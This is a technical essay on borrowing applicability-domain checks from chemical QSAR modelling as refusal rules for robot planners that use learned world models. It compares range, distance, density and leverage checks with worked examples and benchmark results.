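# Applicability domains as refusal rules for planners that use learned world models

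## Learned world models, planners and the idea of an applicability domain

An applicability domain is the region of inputs and outputs in which a predictive model works with a stated reliability. The term comes from chemistry, where toxicologists use statistical models to estimate how poisonous a substance is from its molecular structure. A regulator who receives such an estimate needs to know whether the substance resembles the ones the modellers had data on.

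People who build robots have a similar problem. A planner compares possible actions by their predicted outcomes and picks one. The predictions can come from a learned world model, which is trained on data to predict what follows from a state and an action. Where the training data are sparse, the predictions can be badly wrong, but an ordinary planner still acts on them. A refusal rule consists of a test that can stop the planner from acting on a prediction and a fallback for when it does. The chemists' domain checks could serve as that test, since most need little more than the training data and the new case.

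### What a learned world model takes in and puts out

Control engineers have steered machines with predictive models since the 1960s and 1970s, at first mostly with hand-written equations or simulators. A learned world model puts neural networks in their place. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, describe the usual design as two parts. An encoder $E$ compresses an observation $o_t$, such as a camera image, into a latent state $s_t$, which is a vector of numbers. A predictor $P$ takes the latent state and an action $a_t$ and returns the latent state one step later:

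$$s_t = E(o_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = P(s_t, a_t).$$

The predictor learns from recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that follows. The action input makes it a world model. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only for predictors that depend on the action and are used to compare courses of action, whether they output video, text or vectors. A weather forecast would not qualify, because it does not depend on an action.

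In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) set a robot arm the task of pulling a block out of a stack without toppling the rest. They used a stack of three blocks in simulation and a Jenga tower with a real arm. The observations are images from a camera on the wrist and another that views the scene from outside. In simulation, an action is a small change in the gripper's position and orientation, plus a command to open or close it. An additional network classifies the latent state as a failure or not.

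For the real tower, the researchers recorded 720 trajectories: 480 successful extractions, 90 failures and 150 random movements that never touched the tower. Ninety failures cannot cover all the ways a Jenga tower can fall. Maes and colleagues make the same point about world models in general, because contact between objects may occur only under particular behaviour that the training data may not contain.

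Latent states can be very large. V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot model in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), turns each camera image into a 16 by 16 grid with 1,408 numbers in each cell, or about 360,000 numbers in all. It learned from about 62 hours of video of a robot arm.

### How a planner uses the model

To judge a plan, the planner runs the predictor forward. It starts from the latent state of the current camera image, feeds in the plan's first action, takes the predicted next state, feeds that back in with the second action, and continues to the end of the plan. The resulting chain of predicted transitions is a rollout. The planner then scores the rollout, often by how close it comes to a goal image, here perhaps a photograph of the arm holding the block beside a standing stack. V-JEPA 2-AC's planner adds up the absolute differences between the two latent states:

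$$\hat{c}(a_1, \dots, a_T) = \lVert \hat{z}_T - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert_1,$$

where $\hat{z}_T$ is the latent state predicted after $T$ actions and $z_{\text{goal}}$ is the encoded goal image. The arm carries out only the first action of the cheapest plan, takes a new picture and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control.

No planner can try every plan, so many sample. The cross-entropy method draws random action sequences, keeps those with the lowest predicted cost, shifts its sampling towards them and repeats. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026), one search drew 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds and kept the best 30 each time, which makes 9,000 rollouts before anything moves. For the stack of blocks, the candidates might include a slow straight pull, a pull that lifts first and a sideways yank. The planner can compare them only by the model's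 predictions.

Errors can build up during a rollout. A predictor trained one step at a time has only received latent states that the encoder computed from real images, but in a rollout it receives its own imperfect output. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, found that training on five-step rollouts instead of single steps helped one of their models, but training on rollouts of up to twenty steps did not further extend the range over which it ranked actions reliably.

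The same experiments also show that a planner can fail without any prediction error, and a test of the model's predictions cannot detect such a failure. When Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned model with the real simulator, which predicts perfectly, the success rate of a planner that looked only five steps ahead still fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five to twenty steps away.

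### Why a wrong prediction costs more when a planner acts on it

Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a sideways yank leaves the stack standing. If nobody acts on the prediction, the error lowers the model's average accuracy only slightly. But a planner searching for a quick way to free the block will rank the yank near the top of its options.

The reason is a selection effect. The predicted cost of a plan is its true cost plus an error, $\hat{c}(a) = c(a) + e(a)$. A plan can have a low predicted cost because its true cost is low or because the error is large and negative. The more candidates the planner compares, the more likely it is to choose a plan because of its error. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, attributes the problem to regions where the model was not trained, which is where the search tends to end up.

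Tian and colleagues measured the effect by executing the plan after every round of the search. On a simulated task in which an agent must pass through a door in a wall, the plan succeeded in 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout the standard 30-round search, so anyone who watched only the model's output would have thought the plans were improving. The effect varied across thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved; in the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

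*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives the problem a formal definition. A policy is a rule that assigns actions to states, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$. A model is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{model}}(\pi) > J_{\text{model}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{world}}(\pi') > J_{\text{world}}(\pi).$$

The paper proves that, apart from degenerate cases, large sets of policies practically always contain pairs in which one policy scores higher in the model and the other performs better in reality. The proof establishes that such pairs exist, but not how often a particular planner will encounter one, so measurements like those of Tian and colleagues are still needed.

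The definition depends on ranking, and a more accurate model does not always rank better. Zhu and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small error in the predicted transitions can reverse the choice between two nearly tied actions, while a very large one can leave the value of every policy unchanged. In the blocks example, a mistake about the colour of the table does no harm, but a millimetre's error about where two blocks touch might bring down the tower. Domain checks concern accuracy, so for a planner they are at best a proxy for correct ranking.

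A wrong prediction doesn't have to look odd, either. Seo and colleagues trained a model on images of a simulated car, with no data on what happens when the car enters a certain rectangular area. In a rollout that drove the car into that area, the model predicted images in which the car jumped to a safe spot elsewhere. Each predicted state was of a familiar kind, and the error was in the transition between states.

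### Uncertainty from missing data and uncertainty from noise

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. If the arm has never yanked a block sideways, the model lacks data on sideways yanks, and recording some would help. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty. If the same pull on the same-looking stack only sometimes topples it, more recordings of that pull will improve the estimate of the odds but will not settle what happens next time. This is aleatoric uncertainty, or noise. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that people often treat the two alike when a prediction must be made regardless. A refusal rule has more reason to separate them, because a planner that lacks data should collect more or stay away, while one facing noise should choose an action that works out tolerably either way.

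Whether variation is learnable or effectively noise depends on what the model can observe. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) reports that, in a simulated task where a pusher moves a block, an oversight in the original code made contact between the two frictionless in all the training data. If friction varied, its effects would still follow the simulator's laws, and a model trained on that variation could learn to identify the friction. But if the model's inputs did not reveal friction, the variation would be effectively noise. Likewise, a tight Jenga block and a loose one may look identical in a camera image, and adding a force sensor would make some of that variation learnable.

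A common way to separate noise from lack of knowledge is to use an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting points. The members should converge on similar predictions where data are plentiful, but may differ where data are missing. *JUCAL* (2026) describes the usual interpretation, in which each member's own stated uncertainty estimates the noise and the disagreement between members estimates the lack of knowledge. Seo and colleagues compute this disagreement by subtracting the average spread within single members from the spread of all the members' predictions pooled together.

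Disagreement among models only approximates epistemic uncertainty. According to *JUCAL*, an ensemble of models too simple for the problem will treat the error from their poor fit as noise. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which all the uncertainty is epistemic by the standard measure, although no amount of training data reduces it. Young also proves that disagreement can shrink to zero while the true uncertainty stays positive. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that they are right, especially if they share their data and design.

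### QSARs and the five OECD principles

A quantitative structure–activity relationship, or QSAR, predicts a chemical's property from its structure. The premise is that similar structures behave similarly, and the attraction is that a computer can estimate the result of a laboratory test before anyone runs it. The inputs are descriptors, numbers that describe the molecule. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries, gives an example in the OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship [(Q)SAR] Models* (2007). It is a model of toxicity to the fathead minnow, a small fish, fitted to 86 chemicals:

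$$\log \text{LC}_{50} = -0.723 \,\log K_{\text{ow}} - 2.159.$$

$\text{LC}_{50}$ is the concentration that kills half the fish. The single descriptor, $K_{\text{ow}}$, measures how much more readily the substance dissolves in the oily solvent octanol than in water. Each tenfold rise in $K_{\text{ow}}$ divides $\text{LC}_{50}$ by about five.

Regulators in different countries, and sometimes in different agencies of one country, treated such models differently. An industry workshop in Setubal, Portugal, proposed a set of validation principles in 2002, an OECD expert group tried them out in eleven case studies, and in November 2004 the member countries agreed on a revised list. A model put forward for regulatory use should come with five things:

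1. A defined endpoint. The developer says exactly which effect the model predicts, because different test protocols can give different values.
2. An unambiguous algorithm, so that others can see how the model arrives at a prediction and reproduce it.
3. A defined domain of applicability.
4. Measures of fit, robustness and predictive power, the last of these from chemicals that played no part in building the model.
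5. A mechanistic interpretation, if there is one. The OECD does not reject a model for lacking it.

The 2007 guidance defines the applicability domain as "the response and chemical structure space" where "the model makes predictions with a given reliability". This definition doesn't set the level of reliability, so there is no fixed border between good and bad predictions. A user who demands more reliability gets a smaller domain and has to leave more chemicals unpredicted.

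The guidance illustrates the idea with alcohols. Suppose a chemist knows the narcotic effects of ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol, and fits a line relating the effect to molecular weight. Pentanol lies inside the domain because it belongs to the same family and its weight falls between butanol's and hexanol's. Methanol is lighter than anything in the data and octanol is heavier, so both lie outside, although they belong to the same family.

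The principle on domains calls for a defined domain but leaves the method open, so it does not require a distance, density or leverage check. (Leverage measures how far an input lies from the centre of the training data, scaled by the data's spread in each direction.) The OECD calls its guidance non-prescriptive and reasons that, since there are many ways to express similarity, there will be many ways to draw a domain, some of them based on molecular fragments or on how a poison acts. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) does not prescribe a method either. An engineer who borrows the statistical checks is therefore following the field's custom rather than a legal standard.

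The OECD also notes that a chemical inside the domain may still get a bad prediction, for instance because it poisons by a mechanism absent from the training set, and that one outside may get a good prediction. It says domain methods support expert judgement, but "they cannot in themselves make the decisions". A planner with a refusal rule uses them to make decisions many times a minute, without expert review.

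### From molecules to plans

The two settings line up fairly well.

| Chemistry | Planning with a learned world model |
|---|---|
| Molecule | State and action |
| Descriptor | Latent coordinate |
| Chemicals with measured effects | Recorded transitions |
| Predicted toxicity | Predicted next state, or the cost of a plan |
| Chemical outside the domain | State, action or plan with little support in the training data |
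| Laboratory test | Fallback: stop, follow a safe policy or ask a person |

Roboticists already set rough applicability domains by hand. In the *V-JEPA 2* experiments, the planner could sample only actions that moved the gripper at most about 13 centimetres, because larger movements were unusual in the training data.

The analogy is weakest in the last row of the table. When a QSAR cannot provide a value for a chemical, a laboratory test can, and the chemical can stay in storage until the test is done. When a robot arm stops with a block half out of the tower, stopping provides no new information about the tower and may be unsafe.

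Range and distance checks that are meaningful in a chemist's descriptor space may also mean little in a latent space. Chemists choose descriptors such as $K_{\text{ow}}$ because they understand them and have some reason to connect them with toxicity. Latent coordinates come out of training, without anyone choosing them one by one, and two stacks that are close together in latent space may behave differently when the arm pulls.

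A QSAR model also makes a single prediction, from a chemical structure that is known exactly, whereas a planner needs predictions for a whole sequence of steps. From the second step onward, the state being checked is itself a prediction. If the model wrongly predicts an upright stack at step two, the check at step three is applied to an upright stack, which is well supported by the training data.

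A domain check that works well on ordinary cases could do much worse on plans selected by a planner. Manufacturers do not usually design the solvents they submit for approval to exploit the errors of a fish-toxicity model. But a planner selects the plan with the best predicted score from thousands, which can favor plans whose scores the model overestimates. If the domain check becomes part of the search, the planner makes this selection from among the plans that pass the check.

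## Range, distance and density checks against the training data

The simplest domain checks do not use the model. They compare a new chemical's descriptors with those of the training chemicals and exclude the new chemical if it lies too far from them. These checks are still in everyday use. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), a Python library for computational chemistry, includes eleven domain checks, from plain ranges to nearest-neighbour distances. Each check defines a differently shaped region around the same data, and a small example can show where these regions are wrong.

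### Eight molecules and a gap

Suppose a chemist has toxicity measurements for eight molecules and describes each molecule by two numbers, its size and its oiliness. Four are small and not oily, at (1, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2). Four are large and oily, at (7, 7), (8, 7), (7, 8) and (8, 8). There is nothing in between. Three new molecules arrive:

- a medium molecule at (4.5, 4.5), in the middle of the gap;
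- a mismatched molecule at (7.5, 1.5), large but not oily, a combination that the data lack;
- a near neighbour at (8.1, 7.5), slightly larger than anything in the data but close to four training molecules.

A check that tracks the data closely should exclude the medium and mismatched molecules and accept the near neighbour. The descriptors alone don't show whether the model would predict the medium molecule badly, because that depends on the property. The model may predict well across the gap if toxicity changes smoothly with size, but it probably won't if the mechanism of toxicity changes halfway.

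A robot arm's data can have the same shape. It may include gentle pulls on loose blocks and hard pulls on tight ones, but no hard pulls on loose blocks and no pulls of medium force.

### Boxes and hulls

The bounding box needs only the smallest and largest training value of each descriptor. It accepts a molecule $x$ if

$$\min_i x_{ij} \le x_j \le \max_i x_{ij} \quad \text{for every descriptor } j,$$

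where $x_{ij}$ is descriptor $j$ of training molecule $i$. There is no threshold to choose. In the example both descriptors run from 1 to 8, so the box accepts the medium and the mismatched molecule and excludes the near neighbour because 8.1 is more than 8. It gets all three wrong. The box treats each descriptor separately, so it misses both the gap and the fact that size and oiliness rise together.

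Principal component analysis deals with the second problem. It rotates the axes so that the first points in the direction in which the data vary most, and each later axis points in the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones. Here the first axis runs along the diagonal and the second across it, so a molecule's new coordinates are, apart from a constant factor, the sum and the difference of its two descriptors. The sums in the training data run from 2 to 16 and the differences from −1 to 1. A box on the new axes excludes the mismatched molecule, which has a difference of 6. It includes the medium molecule and the near neighbour, which has a sum of 15.6 and a difference of 0.6. With many descriptors, the user also has to decide how many components to keep.

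The convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains all the training molecules. A molecule lies inside if it is a weighted average of training molecules:

$$x = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

The medium molecule is the average of (2, 2) and (7, 7), so the hull accepts it. The hull excludes the mismatched molecule. It also excludes the near neighbour, because no average of training sizes can exceed 8. The hull fits the outer edge of the data exactly, but it cannot represent a hole. As Schultz, Wang and colleagues point out in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2025), the hull of points on a circle includes the whole empty disc. Hulls also become slow to compute as the number of descriptors grows.

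### Distance to the centre

Another family of checks measures how far a molecule lies from the centroid $\mu$, the average of the training molecules. Chemists mostly use three distances:

$$d_{\text{Euclidean}} = \sqrt{\sum_j (x_j - \mu_j)^2}, \qquad d_{\text{city-block}} = \sum_j |x_j - \mu_j|, \qquad d_{\text{Mahalanobis}} = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top} S^{-1} (x-\mu)}.$$

$S$ is the covariance matrix of the training data, which records how much each descriptor varies and how the descriptors vary together. Euclidean and city-block distances depend on the units, so chemists usually rescale every descriptor to the same spread first. Mahalanobis distance does this by itself and also allows for correlation. (Leverage is a close relative of it.)

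These checks need a threshold. A common choice is the 95th percentile of the training molecules' own distances, which in a set of eight is the largest distance. For Euclidean distance the threshold is 4.95, so the mismatched molecule, at 4.24, and the near neighbour, at 4.69, both pass. Both also pass with city-block distance. With Mahalanobis distance the mismatched molecule fails, scoring 7.94 against a threshold of 1.62. The data spread more than eight times as widely along the diagonal as across it, so Mahalanobis distance gives much more weight to a departure across the diagonal.

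The medium molecule shows the weakness of all three. The centroid of the eight molecules is (4.5, 4.5), in the middle of the gap, so the medium molecule's distance from it is exactly zero, the safest possible value by this measure.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

It helps to measure from the training molecules themselves instead of their average. The $k$-nearest-neighbour check takes the mean distance from $x$ to the $k$ closest training molecules, $x_{(1)}$ to $x_{(k)}$:

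$$\bar d_k(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert x - x_{(i)} \rVert.$$

To set the threshold, the chemist computes the same quantity for each training molecule, leaving out the molecule itself, and again takes the 95th percentile. With $k = 3$, every training molecule in the example has two neighbours at distance 1 and one at 1.41, so the threshold is 1.14. The medium molecule scores 3.79 and the mismatched one 5.52, so the check excludes both. The near neighbour scores 0.74 and passes, so all three molecules now get the desired result.

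The remaining weakness is that one threshold applies to the whole data set. A threshold loose enough for sparse regions is too loose for crowded ones, where the property may change over short distances. *Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain* (Sahigara, Ballabio and colleagues, 2013) gives each training molecule its own threshold. The method first computes a reference distance from the quartiles of the mean neighbour distances. Each training molecule's threshold is then its average distance to all the neighbours within that reference distance. A molecule with no such neighbours gets the smallest threshold in the set, so it brings little into the domain beyond near copies of itself. A new molecule is in the domain if it falls within the threshold of at least one training molecule. The number of training molecules for which this holds is also a rough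 score of how well the data support the prediction.

### Kernel density

A kernel density check places a small hill on every training molecule and adds the hills up. With Gaussian hills of width $s$, and leaving out a constant factor, the density at $x$ is

$$f(x) = \sum_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_i \rVert^2}{2s^2}\right).$$

The domain consists of all points where $f$ is at or above a cut-off, such as the fifth percentile of the densities at the training molecules. It can have several separate pieces, dents and holes. With $s = 1$, each of the eight training molecules has a density of 2.58, including its own hill. The near neighbour has a density of 2.72 and passes. The medium molecule has 0.004 and the mismatched one practically zero, so both fail.

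The check's result depends on the width of the hills. With $s = 4$, they are broad enough to overlap in the gap, which raises the medium molecule's density to 4.53. This is above the cut-off of 4.17, so the check accepts the molecule. If the hills are very narrow, the domain shrinks to small regions around the training molecules and excludes almost all new molecules.

| Check | Medium (in the gap) | Mismatched | Near neighbour |
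|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding box | accepted | accepted | excluded |
| Box on principal components | accepted | excluded | accepted |
| Convex hull | accepted | excluded | excluded |
| Euclidean distance to centroid | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| City-block distance to centroid | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| Mahalanobis distance to centroid | accepted | excluded | accepted |
| Mean distance to 3 nearest neighbours | excluded | excluded | accepted |
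| Kernel density, width 1 | excluded | excluded | accepted |
| Kernel density, width 4 | accepted | excluded | accepted |

### A benchmark from 2012

The example was built to have a gap, and the cruder checks might not fail so clearly on real chemical data. Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, ran all of these checks on two published models of the bioconcentration factor, which measures how much a chemical builds up in an organism, such as a fish, compared with the surrounding water. The models, Model 2 and Model 5 from the EU project CAESAR, are both small neural networks with five descriptors and 378 training compounds.

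The researchers used two test sets. One held the 95 compounds the project set aside at random from the same collection. The other held 108 compounds from EPI Suite, a separate software package, and excluded any that overlapped with the training data. The EPI Suite set is the more realistic test because its compounds resemble the training data less.

They judged each check by how well the model predicted the compounds that remained inside the domain. Their main measure was

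$$Q^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{test}} (\hat y_j - y_j)^2 / n_{\text{test}}}{\sum_{i \in \text{train}} (y_i - \bar y_{\text{train}})^2 / n_{\text{train}}},$$

where $y$ is a measured value, $\hat y$ a predicted one and $\bar y_{\text{train}}$ the training average. A perfect model scores 1. A score of 0 means that the squared errors are as large as the variance of the training data, which is roughly what a person would achieve by always guessing the average. The denominator comes from the training set, so excluding test compounds changes the errors but not the yardstick. The second measure is the root-mean-square error of the excluded compounds minus that of the accepted ones. A positive value means that the check excluded compounds with worse predictions, as it should, and a negative value means that it excluded the better-predicted ones.

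The researchers found no strict rules in the literature for choosing a threshold for the distance checks. They tried the largest training distance, two and three times the average distance, the 95th percentile, and the average plus half a standard deviation. Depending on the threshold, Euclidean distance to the centroid excluded between 1 and 36 of the 108 outside compounds for Model 2. They chose the 95th percentile for the results below. Each cell shows the number of compounds excluded, followed by $Q^2$ for the rest.

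| Check | Model 2, own test set (95) | Model 2, outside set (108) | Model 5, outside set (108) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0; 0.797 | 0; 0.616 | 0; 0.633 |
| Bounding box | 0; 0.797 | 2; 0.678 | 1; 0.634 |
| Box on principal components | 2; 0.804 | 3; 0.688 | 2; 0.634 |
| Convex hull | 22; 0.789 | 31; 0.721 | 21; 0.643 |
| Euclidean, centroid | 7; 0.802 | 12; 0.718 | 11; 0.673 |
| City-block, centroid | 8; 0.801 | 11; 0.705 | 11; 0.665 |
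| Mahalanobis, centroid | 6; 0.791 | 5; 0.624 | 6; 0.621 |
| Euclidean, 5 nearest neighbours | 8; 0.797 | 13; 0.745 | 7; 0.656 |
| City-block, 5 nearest neighbours | 7; 0.799 | 11; 0.741 | 8; 0.657 |
| Mahalanobis, 5 nearest neighbours | 6; 0.801 | 11; 0.735 | 6; 0.631 |
| Kernel density | 29; 0.831 | 46; 0.766 | 47; 0.813 |

Kernel density produced the highest $Q^2$ in every column by excluding the most compounds. For Model 2 on the outside set, it excluded 42.6% of compounds and raised $Q^2$ from 0.616 to 0.766. These figures imply a typical error of about 0.64 log units (a factor of about four) for the compounds it kept and 1.02 log units (a factor of about ten) for those it excluded. The difference is real, but many of the 46 excluded compounds must have had usable predictions.

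The hull excluded 28.7% of the same compounds, with a smaller gain. On Model 2's own test set, it did slightly worse than applying no filter, because the 22 compounds it excluded had a typical error 0.052 log units lower than that of the 73 it kept. A compound just beyond the edge of the data isn't necessarily hard to predict, as the near neighbour in the small example suggests.

Distance to the five nearest neighbours seems to offer the best trade-off between improvement and exclusions for Model 2. It excluded 13 outside compounds and reached 0.745, most of the way to the kernel check's result. (The paper reports an error difference of 1.342 for this check, but its $Q^2$ values imply about 0.86.) For Model 5, it excluded 7 compounds, and the rise was only 0.023. Mahalanobis distance to the centroid was the weakest check overall, although it handled the mismatched molecule well. On both test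 sets, it excluded compounds that Model 5 predicted better than average.

One compound accounts for much of the gains on the outside set. When the researchers set the city-block threshold at the largest training distance, the check excluded only one of the 108 compounds, and Model 2's $Q^2$ rose from 0.616 to 0.676. The error on that compound was 2.7 log units larger than the typical error on the others. Even the bounding box caught an outlier like this. With test sets this small, a few compounds can change the ranking of the checks, so the table supports broad conclusions better than detailed ones. Sahigara and colleagues concluded that no check was good enough for all cases and that a careful user should look at several.

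In their 2013 paper, they returned to Model 2 and its 95 test compounds and showed how much the kernel check depends on its width. A Gaussian kernel of width 0.462 excluded 10 compounds and gave a $Q^2$ of 0.794, marginally below the score with no check. A width of 0.237, which they obtained by cross-validation, excluded 29 and gave 0.831. Their own check, which sets a separate threshold for each training compound, excluded 4 and gave 0.803.

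The 2013 paper also lists the compounds each check excluded, so one can count how many of the worst predictions were among them. Six of the 95 compounds had standardised errors above two, a common warning level for outliers. The check with separate thresholds and the standard five-neighbour check each excluded one of these six. The hull excluded 22 compounds, including two of the six. The narrow kernel, the strictest check, excluded 29, including four of the six; a random 29 would have included about two. The other 25 compounds the kernel excluded did not have unusual errors.

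### Density and prediction error in materials data

Schultz and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the journal *npj Computational Materials*, asked more directly whether low density goes with large errors. They rescale all descriptors, compute the kernel density $f$ of the training materials and turn it into a dissimilarity score:

$$d(x) = 1 - \frac{f(x)}{\max_i f(x_i)}.$$

The score is 0 where the training data is densest. Unlike a Gaussian, the kernel drops to exactly zero at a finite distance, so a material beyond that distance from every training point scores exactly 1.

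They set their cut-off from observed errors instead of a percentile. They hold out part of the data, sometimes whole clusters of similar materials to make the test hard, and call a held-out prediction good if its error is smaller than the property's average deviation from its mean. They then look for the cut-off that maximises F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted predictions that are good) and recall (the share of good predictions that the check accepts). This ties the domain to a stated standard of reliability, which is closer to the OECD's definition than a percentile of distances is.

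They tested four kinds of model on each of five data sets: diffusion in metals, radiation damage in steel, the strength of steel, the temperature at which materials become superconducting, and one synthetic set. Errors generally rose with $d$. In all 20 combinations of model and data set, the score gave some indication of which predictions were good, and F1 exceeded 0.7 in 18.

But F1 somewhat overstates how well the check works. For random forests (models that average many decision trees) on the diffusion data, 57% of the held-out predictions were good. The check accepted 89% of those, and 96% of all the predictions it accepted were good, which would make it an excellent refusal rule. For random forests on the superconductor data, however, 62% of predictions were good both before and after the check, because the best cut-off accepted almost everything. The same thing happened in seven of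 the 20 combinations, and several of those still had an F1 above 0.7.

The results look much better for groups of predictions. The researchers sorted the held-out materials into ten groups by $d$ and checked whether the overall error in each group was lower than that from simply guessing the average. In 16 of the 20 combinations, a single cut-off perfectly separated the groups that passed from those that failed, though the researchers caution that choosing a cut-off from so few groups can overfit. The contrast with single predictions makes sense, because a prediction in an empty region can be right by luck and one in a crowded region can still be wrong. Group averages smooth this out, but a planner acts on one plan at a time and so doesn't benefit from the averaging.

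The same score also identified materials that a metallurgist would consider foreign. For a model trained on steels, it separated copper and aluminium alloys from steels almost perfectly. The separation was poorer on the diffusion data. To make 95% of the accepted materials chemically familiar, the researchers had to lower the cut-off until the check accepted only a fifth of the familiar ones.

Researchers who simulate materials atom by atom have found a similar link between density and error. The review *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) describes a nearest-neighbour density measure that correlates with the errors of learned force models and closely tracks how much a committee of those models disagrees. *A Simple and Scalable Kernel Density Approach for Reliable Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports that a kernel density score also closely tracks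 committee disagreement, across several kinds of chemistry and model.

### Unusual outcomes from ordinary inputs

All of these checks look for unusual inputs. But the OECD's definition of a domain covers the response as well as the chemical structure, and a molecule with an ordinary structure can have an extreme property. Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025) built the *BOOM* benchmark to test this case. For each of ten molecular properties, such as density, heat capacity or dipole moment, they held out the molecules with the values they estimated to be rarest and trained models on the rest. Across more than 150 combinations of model and task, no model did well on every task, and even the best had an average error about three times higher on the held-out extremes than on ordinary test molecules.

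The factor of three shows how much worse predictions can get outside the training distribution. It doesn't show that a domain check would have prevented the errors, because Antoniuk and colleagues chose the extreme molecules by their measured values, which are unknown for a new molecule. Only some of the extreme molecules will have unusual structures.

Checking the predicted value instead would not help much. The models that did badly tended to predict values within the range of the training data, however extreme the true value was, and those predictions would pass a range check. Similarly, the robot arm could make a pull that looks like hundreds of recorded pulls but brings down the tower, while the model predicts one of the mild outcomes in its training data.

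Pre-training on large collections of molecules reduced three models' error on ordinary test molecules by 12% to 35%, but had a negligible effect on their error at the extremes.

### What the checks achieve with well-chosen descriptors

Later comparisons mostly find modest gains. In *QSAR Development for Plasma Protein Binding* (2018), Toma, Gadaleta and colleagues tried seven domain definitions on models that predict how strongly drugs bind to blood proteins. For one model, the most useful definition kept 98% of the test compounds and raised the share of variance explained from 0.65 to 0.68. For another, the best one kept 87% and raised it from 0.70 to 0.72. Because each result is the best of seven, the true gains may be smaller.

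*Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage, 2024) compared eight measures on seven kinds of regression model and five public data sets, which covered subjects such as house prices and wine quality. Some measures, such as nearest-neighbour distance, use only the inputs, and others use the spread of the model's own predictions. The researchers' own measure, which uses the spread of predictions, gave the best results.

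The largest recent test is by Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson (2026), in *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations Can Help Determine When Uncertainty Estimates Are Less Reliable*. They used a three-nearest-neighbour check on 45 public data sets and two from the chemical company Syngenta. The check compares a new molecule's mean neighbour distance $\bar d$ with the mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the same quantity over the training molecules,

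$$z = \frac{\bar d - m}{\sigma},$$

and excludes the molecule if so high a value would have a probability of at most 5% under a normal distribution. Most importantly, the test molecules were not a random sample. They came from later dates than the training data or from separate clusters of structures, which is what a model meets in practice.

Predictions were usually worse outside the domain. This was true for 85% to 100% of the 21 regression data sets, depending on the performance measure, but only one difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. On twelve sets from the ChEMBL database, which records the biological activity of compounds, between 17% and 50% of the differences were significant. On twelve toxicity sets none were, probably because only 4 to 20 compounds fell outside the domain. Across the toxicity and ChEMBL sets, classification accuracy beat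 chance in 46% of the runs outside the domain and 76% inside it, so in about a quarter of runs the model did no better than chance even inside the domain.

For a handful of descriptors that experts chose for their relevance to the property, the evidence supports using a nearest-neighbour or density check and gives little reason to prefer a hull or a distance to the centroid. Such a check reliably finds the rare input that is far from all the data, where the worst errors often are, while excluding few predictions. A stricter threshold lowers the average error further but excludes many good predictions for each bad one, and no threshold guarantees that an individual prediction is accurate.

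Much of this depends on the choice of descriptors. In the five-descriptor models, somebody had already discarded the irrelevant differences between molecules. Hosni and colleagues used 1,024 inputs per molecule, but each recorded structural fragments. Their distance measured how many fragments two molecules share, so chemical knowledge still defined what counted as near. In *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance*, Jacobs, Schultz and colleagues (2024) attached the kernel density check to 33 models. They used only features of composition and similar tabular data because nobody had validated the check on anything else. Where the features came from the chemical elements, there were usually 25 of them. Schultz and colleagues recommend about 50 features or fewer, and suggest the latent space of a deep network as a possible extension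 they have not tried.

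## Leverage and its relatives

The checks in the previous section measure where a new case lies relative to the training data, whatever the kind of model. Leverage also uses only the inputs, but it comes from linear regression, where it gives exactly how much less certain a prediction becomes as the input moves away from the data. Researchers in reinforcement learning and molecular simulation use closely related formulas, which have served as working refusal rules in molecular simulation for about ten years.

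### From linear regression to leverage

Suppose a chemist has measured $n$ chemicals and writes each one as a row $x$, made up of a 1 for the intercept followed by $p$ descriptors. The rows form the matrix $X$, and the measurements form the vector $\mathbf{y}$. Linear regression assumes that each measurement is

$$y = x^{\top}\beta + \varepsilon,$$

where $\beta$ holds the unknown coefficients and $\varepsilon$ is independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The least-squares estimate is $\hat\beta = (X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}\mathbf{y}$, so the prediction for a new chemical is a weighted sum of the old measurements:

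$$\hat y = x^{\top}\hat\beta = w^{\top}\mathbf{y}, \qquad w = X(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x.$$

The noise in each old measurement enters the prediction with the same weight. The variance of the prediction is therefore

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat y) = \sigma^2 w^{\top}w = \sigma^2\, x^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x = \sigma^2 h.$$

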